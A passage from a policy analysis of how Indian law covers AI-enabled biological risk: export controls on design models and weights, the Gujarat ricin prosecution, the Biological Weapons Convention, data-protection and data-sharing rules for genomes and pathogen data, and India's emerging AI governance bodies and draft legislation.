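Design tools are harder to classify than their outputs. A model trained on millions of proteins from across nature is no more related to a listed virus than to the rest of biology. If that connection were enough to require a licence, much ordinary laboratory software would need one too. A model that a company has tuned on one listed virus, to predict which mutations help the virus spread, has a much stronger connection. Many real tools will fall between these two cases.

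The list defines "software" as programs, so a model's weights, which are numbers that a program uses, do not clearly qualify. They fit better under "technology", which includes algorithms and models, though the drafters were probably thinking of engineering models. The category may not matter much, because published technology and published software are both exempt. Weights released for anyone to download and share would normally be outside the list, but if the developer's licence forbids sharing them further, they may not be in the public domain.

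| Item leaving India | Position under the SCOMET list | Settled or interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| A listed microbe or toxin | Needs a licence, or is banned | Settled |
| Synthetic DNA that codes for a toxin listed in Category 2 | Needs a licence | Settled |
| An unpublished design for making a listed virus more dangerous | Probably needs a licence | Interpretation |
| A private tool tuned to one listed virus | May need a licence | Interpretation |
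| A general-purpose biological design tool | Probably outside Category 2 | Interpretation |
| Weights that anyone may download and share | Exempt | Mostly settled, from the definition of public domain |

Developers also have to check the rest of the list. A model or the hardware it runs on could fall under Category 7, on emerging technologies, or Category 8, on computers and electronics, for reasons unrelated to biology. The September 2025 revision brought Category 7 into operation, according to ELP (2025).

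Under the 2005 Act, having an AI model is very unlikely to count as possessing a biological weapon, because a model is not a microbe or a toxin. But someone who uses a model to design a weapon might be "developing" one. The Act doesn't define that word. A prosecutor could point to the SCOMET list's glossary, which includes design and design research in "development", but a court would not have to accept a definition written for export licences.

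The Act's ban on knowingly exporting technology for a weapon is a better fit, because it applies whether or not the technology is on a list. An Indian company would commit an offence if it sold a private model to a foreign weapons programme, knowing what it was for. It probably would not commit one if it knew only that some customer might misuse the model.

DGFT could remove much of this uncertainty by adding an entry for certain biological models, as it did for synthesisers. That would be worth doing for private models that can redesign listed viruses. But it would have a limited effect on what people in India can do, because the most capable models they use come from American companies, and a model already in the country doesn't need an export licence.

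### Import controls

India regulates biological imports mainly to keep out disease. Under the Livestock Importation Act, 1898, the central government can restrict or ban imports of animals and animal products that might carry infection. The Plant Quarantine Order of 2003 generally requires importers of plants and seeds to have a health certificate from the exporting country and an import permit. The Rules 1989 require approval to import hazardous microorganisms and engineered organisms.

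These controls work best when people declare what they are bringing in. An inspector can find beetles in a shipment of timber, but is much more likely to miss a few dried microbes in an unlabelled tube. The controls also apply only to physical things, so they don't cover downloading a design tool or a genome sequence.

### Why criminal law acts late: the Gujarat ricin case

Much of what goes into a biological plot is legal to own. Castor seeds contain ricin, but India grows most of the world's castor, and the police can't treat every buyer as a suspect. The same goes for blenders, laboratory glassware and chatbots. Criminal law usually becomes useful once there is evidence of what someone intends to do with them.

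The alleged plot in Gujarat is a good test of this. In November 2025 the state's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped a doctor from Hyderabad at a toll plaza near Ahmedabad. He had trained in China but had not passed the exam he needed to practise in India. Police found three pistols, about 30 cartridges and nearly four litres of castor oil in his car, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed*. They arrested two other men as well. Police said the doctor had raw materials and chemicals at home and was two stages away from producing ricin. No court has yet ruled on whether any of the three is guilty.

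*Hyderabad Doctor Arrested In Gujarat Had Turned Home Into Ricin Poison-Making Lab* (ETV Bharat, 2025) reports, citing police sources, that the doctor's family had already confronted him several times about his experiments, and that he had said he was working on a valuable commercial chemical. On its own, that explanation described lawful work, but carrying the pistols without a licence is a crime whatever their owner plans to do.

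The National Investigation Agency (NIA), the central counter-terrorism police, took over the case in January 2026. It alleges that the men worked for Islamic State handlers abroad and planned to poison people in public places, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. The prosecution's evidence of intent includes contact with a handler on Telegram and a video in which the doctor allegedly swore loyalty. The published allegations cover seeds, guns, money and messages, but not AI.

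In August 2026 a special court refused the doctor bail. According to Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*, the judge held that a doctor must know how dangerous ricin is, and that the home laboratory and unlicensed weapons made the accused's malicious intent clear. The Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act (UAPA), India's main anti-terrorism law, requires a court to refuse bail if there are reasonable grounds to think the accusations are true on their face, so the refusal is not a verdict.

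By 19 November 2026 the court had framed charges against all three men, according to a later ETV Bharat report (2026), so the case can go to trial. The evidence included ricin found in a pressing machine, but a machine that had pressed castor seeds for oil might contain traces of ricin anyway. The prosecution will therefore need the other evidence to show that somebody was trying to extract it.

Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* lists charges under UAPA, the general criminal code and the Arms Act. It doesn't mention the 2005 Act, even though that law deals specifically with biological and chemical weapons. One possible reason is that UAPA covers conspiracy and preparation for a terrorist act. The 2005 Act covers attempts to make a weapon, but it punishes preparation only by people who supply terrorists or other non-state actors. If the doctor was two stages away from producing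 ricin, his lawyers could argue that he had prepared to make a weapon but had not yet attempted it.

If the police account is right, the law worked, since officers made the arrests before anyone was poisoned. But they had many reasons to investigate. A person who worked alone, owned no guns and never contacted a handler would give them far fewer. If he worked in a laboratory, his job would explain most of what they found, and a dangerous design file on his laptop might look much like a vaccine researcher's.

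PRAHAR, the counter-terrorism policy the home ministry released in February 2026, describes stopping terrorists from getting and using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material as a continuing challenge for the security agencies. As a policy, it can set priorities for those agencies, but it can't create an offence or require a laboratory or DNA supplier to do anything.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

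Much of this law exists because India belongs to the BWC. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. They must also pass whatever measures they need to enforce this at home. The 2005 Act takes its definition of a biological weapon almost word for word from the treaty, so the treaty covers AI-designed agents for the same reason the Act does.

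The weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is that nobody checks whether members comply. It has a small support unit and relies on members to report on themselves, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. India has long favoured a legally binding verification system.

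Verification would be difficult even if everyone wanted it, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons agents, whereas a missile silo has one obvious use. AI makes verification harder because a weapons programme could do more of its early work on computers, leaving less for inspectors to find. Inspectors could still look for signs of production and testing, which can't be done entirely on computers.

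India also joined the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items, in January 2018. The group's decisions are not legally binding, but members are expected to reflect them in their national lists. The threshold for DNA synthesisers on India's SCOMET list matches the group's. Because an Indian rule on its own would mostly send buyers elsewhere, membership gives India a way to push for controls on biological design tools that other exporting countries would adopt too.

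In December 2025 India hosted a conference in New Delhi for the BWC's fiftieth anniversary. S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, pointed out that the treaty has no compliance system, no permanent technical body and no way to track new science. India proposed a framework for how countries carry out the treaty at home that would cover high-risk agents, oversight of dual-use research, domestic reporting and incident handling.

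These proposals are sensible, but India itself still seems to lack a binding policy on dual-use research. Adopting one would make its case more convincing to other members, and India could do so without waiting for them to agree.

Agreement is likely to be slow because members decide by consensus, which lets a single country block a proposal that all the others support. Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance and verification, and were due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

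## Do India's data laws cover the biological data that AI models use?

India's data-protection law covers a patient's genome but not the genome of the virus that infected her, even though the virus's genome would usually be more useful to an attacker. Most of the law doesn't take effect until May 2027. Other policies apply to data on viruses and bacteria, but the government wrote them mainly to make scientists share their data and to give India a share of any profits, so they contain little about how much harm the data could do.

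### Who has to follow the DPDP Act?

India's general law on personal data is *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), or DPDP Act. It covers digital data about any identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to use the data must comply, whether that is a hospital, a company such as a genetic-testing start-up, a university or a government body. A foreign company, such as an American AI developer, must also comply if it uses the data to offer goods or services to people in India.

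The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. If someone posts her own genome on an open website, a developer can train a model on it without asking her. It is unclear whether the Act protects her brother, who shares much of her DNA but hasn't consented.

In most other cases the organisation needs the person's consent. Consent must be specific to a stated purpose, cover only the data needed for that purpose, and be as easy to withdraw as to give. A patient who agrees to a test for cancer risk hasn't agreed to let the laboratory's parent company train a drug-discovery model on her genome.

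If she withdraws her consent, the organisation must stop using her data and erase it, unless a law requires or allows it to continue. The Act doesn't specify what happens to a model that has already learned from her genome. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, so the developer could argue that it can keep the model. Retraining a large model each time someone withdrew consent would be very expensive, but a model that isn't retrained can sometimes reveal parts of the data it learned from.

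An organisation can use personal data without consent to respond to a medical emergency, or to provide treatment or health services during an epidemic, an outbreak or another threat to public health. Government bodies can also do so to carry out functions that a law gives them. During an outbreak of a new disease, a hospital could therefore send a patient's genetic data to another hospital treating similar cases. The first hospital would find it much harder to justify giving all its records to a company that wanted to build a general medical model.

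### Does genetic data get special treatment?

The Act has no special category for genetic or health data, so a genome gets the same basic protection as a phone number. The European Union, by contrast, bars organisations from processing genetic or health data unless they meet one of a short list of conditions. A single category keeps the Indian law simple, but it treats all leaks alike, even though a person cannot change her genome after a leak the way she could change her phone number.

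The government could still impose stricter rules on large genomic databases without going back to Parliament. It can name organisations as "significant data fiduciaries", based partly on the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. These organisations must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor, and must assess their risks every year. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued by the electronics and information technology ministry (MeitY), also require them to keep in India any personal data the government specifies, which could include genomic data.

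### The research exemption

The DPDP Act doesn't apply to personal data needed for research or statistics if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets the standards in the Rules. Those standards require researchers to act lawfully, use only the data they need, keep it only as long as they need it, and protect it with reasonable security.

This exemption could matter more for AI than anything else in the Act. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 genomes to find patterns linked to diabetes. It makes no decisions about the people whose genomes it uses, so if the training counts as research, the Act doesn't require their consent. The Act doesn't define research or limit it to universities and non-profit work. The company would have a strong case that its training is research if it published its findings, but a weaker one if it was only building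 a product. Once a doctor uses the model to choose a patient's treatment, the exemption no longer covers that patient's data.

Other rules fill part of this gap. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) expects researchers to get ethical approval, and usually consent, before they study people. It also issued guidelines on AI in healthcare in 2023, but *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (Sarawagi and Namdeo, 2026) finds that these apply little beyond patient care and don't cover AI-assisted biological design.

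### Penalties, and when they start

An organisation that fails to take reasonable security measures can be fined up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), and one that doesn't report a breach can be fined up to ₹200 crore. Most other violations carry a maximum penalty of ₹50 crore. The penalty for breaking the Rules 1989 is ₹15 lakh (1.5 million rupees), so a laboratory could be fined much more for leaking its patients' records than for mishandling a dangerous microbe.

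None of these penalties applies yet. The definitions and the provisions that create the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, took effect on 13 November 2025. A year later the government opened registration for consent managers, companies that will help people track the permissions they have given. The rest starts on 13 May 2027, as the law firm Vaish Associates explains in *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 Phase II Commences* (2026). That includes the research exemption and the rules on consent, security and breaches. Individuals can't file privacy complaints with the Board until then, according to another law firm, King Stubb & Kasiva, in *Technology Law Updates November 2026* (2026).

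On 14 November 2026, six months after the ministry invited applications, the Data Protection Board still had no chairperson or members to hear complaints, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*. Mondaq's *Building The Consent Layer* notes that challenges to the law are also pending before the Supreme Court.

Until May 2027, companies must follow older rules from 2011, which are available in the World Intellectual Property Organization's online collection of laws. These rules classify medical records, health conditions and biometric information as sensitive data, but they mention DNA only as a way of confirming someone's identity. A genome from a cancer clinic would probably count as a medical record, but one from an ancestry website might not. The rules apply to companies and similar private bodies, so they probably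 don't cover government hospitals.

When the DPDP Act replaces these rules, government hospitals will come under general data-protection duties, but health data will lose its special status. Patients will also lose a way to seek compensation from companies that harm them by handling sensitive data negligently, because penalties under the Act go to the government.

### A patient's genome and a virus's genome

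Suppose a woman in Kochi is admitted to hospital with unusually severe flu. The hospital sequences her genome to check for a rare immune disorder, and it also sequences the genome of the virus from her throat swab.

A patient's genome is personal data under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. From May 2027, a hospital will need the patient's consent or one of the Act's exceptions to use it, and will have to protect it and tell the patient if it leaks. Removing the patient's name may not be enough to take the file outside the Act, because a genome is close to unique and somebody could match it to a relative's profile in a genealogy database.

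The virus's genome, only about 13,500 letters long, isn't data about the patient, so the DPDP Act doesn't apply to it. The date, ward and age that usually accompany such a sequence might identify her, especially if hers is one of the first cases. Once the hospital removes those details, the Act doesn't prevent it from posting the sequence online or giving it to an AI company.

The risk of misuse is mostly greater for a virus's genome than for a person's, because a model could learn from the viral genome and a laboratory could try to build it. Someone who stole the woman's genome could embarrass her or discriminate against her, but would learn almost nothing about how to cause an outbreak. IndiaBioscience raises the possibility of weapons tailored to the biological traits of one part of a population, which would make large collections of human genomes a security concern. That remains speculative,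 and such a weapon would be very hard to aim because human populations overlap so much genetically.

One ordinary flu sequence adds little to the huge number already public. The more worrying data comes from experiments that change a virus and measure whether it spreads better or escapes immunity. Such results can teach a model which changes make a virus more dangerous. They contain no personal data, so a privacy law can't protect them.

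### Rules on sharing biological data

The main policy on other biological data is the Department of Biotechnology's *Biotech-PRIDE Guidelines* (2021). They cover all biological data from research in India, including DNA sequences, protein structures and medical images. The guidelines aim to increase sharing. Indian scientists were depositing data in foreign repositories or keeping it to themselves, although taxpayers had often paid for it. When the guidelines came out, the science minister said India needed its own database for Indian research, according to the government's press office, PIB (2021).

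The guidelines forbid sharing "sensitive data", which can be sensitive for personal, conservation (e.g. the location of a rare orchid) or national-security reasons. The national-security category could in principle include details of how to make a virus more dangerous, but the definition doesn't mention pathogens and relies on other laws to establish what is sensitive. The closest provision in those laws is the SCOMET export list, which exempts anything in the public domain.

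The Indian Biological Data Centre in Faridabad stores the data. The department's *Framework for Exchange of Data (FeED) Protocols for Implementation of Biotech-PRIDE Guidelines* (2025) sets out the centre's procedures, including three levels of access. Anyone can use open data, users need permission for managed data, and the centre stores "no access" data but doesn't release it.

The scientist who submits the data proposes a level, and a group of experts reviews the choice. The same group decides who may use managed data, preferably within 45 days. It considers whether applicants are qualified and genuine, and normally expects an institutional email address. Approved users must keep the data safe and may not pass it on. It is unclear whether releasing a model trained on the data would count as passing it on, since the model could give outsiders much of what the data contains without being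 a copy of it.

The protocols encourage scientists to choose open access unless the data belongs in another level. The three labels show who can see data but not what it could be used for, so they would give little help to an influenza researcher deciding whether her experimental results were too dangerous to publish. But the system could control hazardous data with few changes, because the centre already has the access levels, expert reviewers and a link to an inter-ministerial committee that includes the home ministry. It mainly needs a test for hazard and reviewers who know enough about misuse to apply it.

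A researcher with public funding has a strong reason to follow the protocols, because funders are supposed to check that she has submitted her data before they release more money. A company that sequences microbes with its own money has much less reason to follow them, because it doesn't depend on those funders.

### Digital sequence information

Biodiversity treaties use the term "digital sequence information" for genetic sequences stored as data. A company that once had to collect a plant or microbe may now need only its sequence, and an AI developer can train a model on millions of sequences from around the world.

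India's Biological Diversity Act, 2002, protects the country's control over its plants, animals and microbes and its share of the profits from them. Foreign companies need approval from the National Biodiversity Authority to use these resources, and Indian researchers need it before they transfer research results to foreigners, though publishing a paper is generally exempt. The Act excludes human genetic material but may cover the genome of a bacterium from Indian soil.

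The Act doesn't name digital sequence information, but the authority's 2025 regulations on benefit sharing cover it. These regulations will be hard to enforce against AI companies. If a model trained on ten million sequences helps to design a profitable enzyme, nobody can easily say how much the 500 sequences from India helped. The international Cali Fund avoids this problem by asking large companies that benefit from sequence data to contribute a small share of their profits or revenue, but the contributions are voluntary.

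These rules could slow the flow of dangerous data by accident, because a foreign laboratory has to apply before it can get certain unpublished results. But the application mainly concerns ownership and payment, so the authority might approve a risky project if the company agreed to pay its share, and a harmless project could fail over the terms.

| Rules | Main thing they protect | Do they restrict data by hazard? |
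|---|---|---|
| DPDP Act and Rules | Privacy | No |
| Biotech-PRIDE guidelines and FeED protocols | Sharing, with safeguards for privacy | Only where data counts as sensitive for national security |
| Biological Diversity Act | India's control over its biological resources, and its share of the profits | Not directly |
| SCOMET list | National security | Yes, for some unpublished information leaving India |

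### Should India grade pathogen data by risk?

In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed sorting biological data into levels, similar to laboratory biosafety levels, before developers train models on it. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model how to make pathogens more dangerous, such as results that link particular mutations to faster spread. Approved researchers could still use this data under supervision on secure computers.

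The case for common rules on training data is that data is one of the few things a developer can control before a model exists, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The Evo 2 team, for example, left certain viruses out of its training data. Without common rules, each developer has to decide alone what to leave out, and a careful one gains little if a competitor includes everything.

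The main objection is that sharing genetic data openly saves lives. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had used it to design a vaccine, which volunteers began receiving in March. Laboratories around the world used the same sequence to make diagnostic tests, and later compared new sequences to spot variants, including Delta, which scientists first identified in India. Requiring each laboratory to get a committee's permission would have delayed all of this. A 45-day wait, though acceptable for a study of crop proteins, is far too long in the second week of an epidemic.

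Restrictions would also come too late for most existing data. Copies of published sequences are already on computers around the world, and developers can add them to a model that was trained without them. A strict Indian rule might only send Indian scientists back to foreign repositories, a habit Biotech-PRIDE was meant to end. Scientists at poorer institutions could lose the most, since they are less likely to have the contacts and paperwork that approval requires.

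I think these objections defeat any plan to restrict ordinary pathogen genomes, but they are weaker against limits on new experimental results. Surveillance depends on knowing which viruses are circulating, and rarely on the full results of an experiment that made one spread better. Vaccine designers are a partial exception, because they use data on immune escape to predict which variants will appear next. That is a good reason to give them quick access to such data, but not to give everyone the same access.

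India could try this on a small scale at the Indian Biological Data Centre. The SCOMET list's note on dangerous genetic changes could serve as a first draft of the hazard test, and data that met the test would go into managed access. Naturally occurring sequences would stay open by default, and officials would need the power to release restricted data immediately during an outbreak. IndiaBioscience has called for a new policy on the safety, security and privacy of biological data used in AI models, but doesn't propose levels of this kind.

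### Can someone steal or change the data?

Access rules don't protect biological data if attackers can break into the systems that hold it. Sarawagi and Namdeo warn that attackers could steal sensitive biological data, tamper with networked instruments or sabotage high-containment laboratories, and that AI could help them find weaknesses. Their article is a general survey and doesn't document such an attack on an Indian biology laboratory. But Indian medical institutions have been vulnerable. In November 2022, attackers encrypted about 1.3 terabytes of data on five servers at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, and staff had to register patients by hand for about two weeks.

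Data theft is the most obvious danger, but changes to data could be harder to notice. If an intruder altered sequencing results, health officers might miss a new variant or waste days investigating one that didn't exist. A model trained on corrupted data could give bad predictions for years. Computers in a modern BSL-3 laboratory may also control the air pressure and monitor the freezers, so a cyberattack there could compromise biosafety.

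India's broadest cybersecurity duties come from directions that CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, issued in April 2022. Companies, data centres and government organisations must report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them and keep system logs for 180 days, whether or not the data is personal. The government can also designate a computer system as critical if its loss would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health, and a national pathogen database might qualify. Designation brings tighter security rules and heavier punishment for intruders.

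The DPDP Rules will add more detailed duties for personal data. Organisations will have to protect it with measures such as encryption, control who can open files, keep backups, and store access logs for a year. After a breach, they will have to tell the people affected and the Data Protection Board without delay, and give the Board a fuller account within 72 hours.

Suppose that in June 2027 a thief copies two folders from a virology institute. One contains the genomes of 200 patients, and the other contains unpublished results on mutations that help a virus escape vaccines.

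| Duty | Patients' genomes | Virus results |
|---|---|---|
| Report to CERT-In within six hours | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the Data Protection Board and the people affected | Yes | No |
| Penalty of up to ₹250 crore for poor security | Yes | No |
| Report to the Institutional Biosafety Committee within 24 hours | Probably not | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the Department of Biotechnology's handbook deals mostly with the theft of physical samples. WHO's broader definition of biosecurity would plainly cover the theft of the virus results. An institute that follows its incentives will spend most of its security budget on the first folder, although theft of the second could do far more harm.

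Sarawagi and Namdeo recommend specific cybersecurity standards for automated laboratories and for online services that analyse biological data. These would include encryption, audit records that nobody can alter, and software, possibly run with the help of AI, that flags unusual activity. India could introduce much of this for its most dangerous laboratories without a new law, because the Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation could ask about network security whenever it audits a BSL-3 laboratory to renew its certificate. The committee never inspects the ordinary offices and data centres that hold most genomic databases. Until May 2027, the only firm duty on the operators of those databases may be to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

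## Who is responsible for the risks of AI models in India?

No Indian authority is specifically responsible for checking whether an AI model could help someone cause an outbreak. The government's AI guidelines are voluntary, and the institute that is meant to test models was not fully running in November 2026. For now, the companies and scientists who develop the models make most safety decisions. The government is drafting an AI law that may require safety tests for the most powerful models. It is also promoting AI in biology as a source of economic growth.

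### The guidelines of November 2025

In July 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a committee to work out how India should govern AI. The committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are recommendations, so companies are legally required to follow them only where existing law already requires the same thing.

One of the committee's seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. The committee concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. It wanted the authority for each sector to regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

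This approach works well in banking, where the Reserve Bank already supervises the companies that use AI. It works badly for biological design because the rules of the nearest thing to a sector regulator, the Department of Biotechnology (DBT), don't cover most work done on a computer.

The committee described AI as a dual-use technology and compared it with nuclear energy, biotechnology and electricity. It meant only that AI can do good or harm, which is much looser than the idea of dual-use research of concern. It also listed threats to national security among the risks. Sarawagi and Namdeo think this wording allows the government to act on biological risks from AI. That seems right, but the wording doesn't require anyone to act.

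The committee wanted India to assess AI risks using "empirical evidence of harm". That standard suits software that decides who gets a loan, because officials can count the people it wrongly turned down, but it is a poor guide to engineered outbreaks, since the first one could kill many people. For biology, officials would need evidence that comes before the harm, such as laboratory trials of uplift and records of the dangerous requests that AI companies block.

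The guidelines contain a useful precedent. The committee noticed that AI could reveal the sex of a foetus from a pregnancy scan, which might help people get around India's ban on sex selection, so it asked for a review of that law with AI in mind. The government could order a similar review of the Rules 1989 to address biological design tools.

### The bodies that are supposed to manage AI risk

The guidelines rely on three national bodies.

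| Body | Main role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance and Economic Group | Coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators | At work since April 2026, with the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advises the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law | At work since April 2026, with MeitY's most senior civil servant as chair |
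| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Researches AI safety and develops draft standards and tests | Announced in January 2025, but not fully operational |

The committee had proposed an "AI Governance Group". The government added "Economic" to the name and gave the group a lot of work on jobs, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. The group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether India has the data, skills and legal framework for them and can cope with the effect on workers. The published criteria don't mention the damage someone could do by misusing a tool. But the group must also study emerging risks and the need for legal changes, so it could choose to examine biological risks.

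Those members include the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser and the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* also names several members of the expert committee, including two from the Indian Institutes of Technology and representatives of three industry bodies. None of the people it names is known mainly for work on biosecurity. Sarawagi and Namdeo want the committee to include biosecurity experts. Adding them would be quick and cost little. The committee can only advise, but its tasks already include identifying risks and regulatory gaps, according to IANS's *MeitY forms tech-policy panel to guide AI governance group*.

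The Safety Institute matters most for biological risk because it is the only one of the three meant to develop tests. It is planned as a central hub linked to companies and research institutions. In the foreword to the guidelines, MeitY's secretary wrote as if the institute already existed, but the ministry didn't advertise for a director until May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. In November 2026, a year after the guidelines came out, Mint's *AI governance* reported that efforts to make the institute operational were still under way.

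The government doesn't seem to have published the institute's budget or staff numbers. Its parent programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has had trouble spending its budget. Sachdeva reports in *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption* that the mission spent only about ₹800 crore (8 billion rupees) of its 2025–26 allocation, and that its allocation for 2026–27 was halved to ₹1,000 crore. So a lack of money is probably not the main reason for the delay.

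There is no public sign that any of these bodies has tested a model for biological risk. Two of them exist to coordinate and advise, and the third is still getting started. According to the Hindustan Times article, no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, has also pointed out a lack of Indian benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

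Writing the questions for a biological test would be easier than running it. A serious test needs experts who can judge whether an answer would help an attacker, a secure place to keep the results, and a version of the model without its usual filters, which only the developer can provide if the model is private. Britain's AI Security Institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other companies. India's huge market gives it bargaining power, but it can't use an offer of early access until it has people to do the testing.

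### What the IT Act and the healthcare guidelines cover

The Information Technology Act, 2000, deals with electronic records, computer crime and online platforms. Section 79 protects "intermediaries", such as search engines and internet providers, from liability for what other people post, provided they don't choose who receives the content or alter it. The guidelines committee thought many AI systems would not qualify, because they generate content themselves. It wanted Parliament to amend the Act to make clear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

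That would help people harmed by deepfakes or defamation, but it would do little about biological design. Protection from liability only matters if the content is unlawful, and a design for a dangerous protein usually isn't unlawful inside India unless the person supplying it is knowingly helping someone make a weapon.

In February 2026, India's IT ministry (MeitY) amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to require labels on AI-generated content, mainly because of deepfakes. A label can warn viewers that a video is fake, but it doesn't improve safety when a scientist asks a model for a protein sequence, because the scientist already knows that a model generated it.

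The 2023 healthcare guidelines from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) don't fill this gap. According to Sarawagi and Namdeo, they deal with consent, privacy, safety, fairness and clinical testing, and require a human to make the important medical decisions. They would therefore matter to a hospital that uses AI to read chest X-rays, but not to a virologist who uses a design tool to alter a virus, because she has no patient and makes no clinical decision. In February 2026, the health ministry launched an AI strategy and a platform for evaluating medical models, but a model that diagnoses patients very well could still give dangerous help to someone outside the hospital.

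Other regulators moved faster in 2026. The stock market regulator extended its rules on algorithmic trading to all stockbrokers, and the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on the risks of financial models. A draft from the telecoms regulator would make telecom companies answerable for the AI they use, including systems they buy from others, and require them to report serious failures. None of these measures concerns biology, but the telecoms approach is worth copying. DBT could make laboratories answerable for their design tools in the same way, which would be much easier than regulating every developer.

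Government sources told Business Standard in September 2026 that companies already have to report AI safety incidents (*No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). They probably meant the duty to report cyber incidents to CERT-In. But a chatbot that explains something dangerous to a user hasn't been hacked and is technically working normally, so the company might have no duty to tell anyone in India. The guidelines committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, which could collect such cases. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists the database as a medium-term goal.

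### Is India about to pass an AI law?

The government changed its position on AI legislation in October 2026. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that on 8 October Vaishnaw said the "time has come" to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. Officials described the paper as the first formal step towards a statute, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. The paper is supposed to cover who should regulate AI, how to assign responsibility for harm, and what safeguards to require.

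NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said that a draft law was in its final stages by mid-November. They said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, a 60-day public consultation and legislation in Parliament's Budget Session. But on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper was late. The Budget Session usually runs from about the end of January to April. If the consultation begins in January and lasts 60 days, the government will have only a few weeks left in the session to read the responses, revise the bill and get it through Parliament.

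In early December 2026, India had no AI statute and no binding rule on what a model may do in biology. Officials have publicly mentioned topics including deepfakes, cybersecurity and algorithmic harm. The tests for powerful models could still cover biological risks, since the leading American companies already test for them.

A law aimed at "the most powerful models" would probably miss most biological design tools if it defined power by general ability or the amount of computing used in training. A tool that only redesigns viral proteins could fall far below either threshold and still be more useful to a skilled attacker than a chatbot. The law would need a separate test for specialised models, based on their capabilities and training data.

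### India's plans for AI in biology

The Department of Biotechnology (DBT) leads BioE3 (Biotechnology for Economy, Environment and Employment), India's main policy for the biotechnology industry. The policy treats "BioAI", the use of AI in biology, as a priority, and the IndiaAI Mission helps with computing. Voice&Data reported that scientists and company leaders at a summit session in February 2026 discussed using AI to find drugs, design enzymes and improve microbes that make chemicals. They also warned that generative models make mistakes unless scientists keep checking their output against experiments.

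BioE3 also includes a national network of biofoundries, which are laboratories where software and robots help scientists design a piece of DNA, build it, test what it does and use the results to improve the next design. The GPT-5 experiment at Ginkgo used a similar cycle. A biofoundry would let a small Indian company run hundreds of experiments without buying its own robots.

This could help or harm biosecurity. Automation removes some of the practical difficulty that has held back novices, but good checks on users and their designs are far easier to put into a few publicly funded biofoundries than into hundreds of separate laboratories. The checks are also cheaper to add before the biofoundries open, while the software that accepts jobs is still being written.

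*Roadmap for Building India as a Leading BioEconomy Powerhouse by 2035*, published in July 2026 by the government's advisory body NITI Aayog, proposes six national missions, a ₹50,000-crore fund and a high-level committee to coordinate ministries. One mission, One Health Grid, focuses on "Zoonosis + BioSecurity" (zoonosis means disease that passes from animals to people). ICMR and the health ministry would run it to detect outbreaks early and prepare for them.

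That is a sensible aim, but it treats biosecurity as starting once people or animals fall ill. Another mission, BioX Foundry, is meant to produce 100 synthetic-biology start-ups by 2035. The roadmap's summary table doesn't mention biosecurity beside that mission, even though its start-ups would be engineering organisms.

The proposed National BioData Council would set standards for biological and health data and let people share it securely. If the government creates it, the council could also write the hazard test that the Indian Biological Data Centre lacks.

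NITI Aayog also wants regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under special rules and close supervision, for synthetic biology and AI-designed drugs. A sandbox could help regulators learn how to review AI-generated designs. But officials under pressure to speed up approvals may relax containment or misuse checks along with paperwork requirements.

### How big is the bioeconomy?

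The bioeconomy is the part of the economy that uses biology to make things, from vaccines to industrial enzymes. Sources give two figures for the size of India's bioeconomy, $165 billion and $195.3 billion. They differ mostly because the first is for 2024 and the second for 2025, which implies growth of about 18 per cent in a year.

NITI Aayog's roadmap describes growth from $10 billion in 2014 to $195.3 billion in 2025 as "sixteen-fold", but it is closer to twenty-fold. Sixteen-fold fits the 2024 figure, so the roadmap may pair an updated total with an old multiple. Its figures of $691 billion by 2035 and $2.6 trillion by 2047 are targets. Reaching the first would take growth of about 13.5 per cent a year for ten years.

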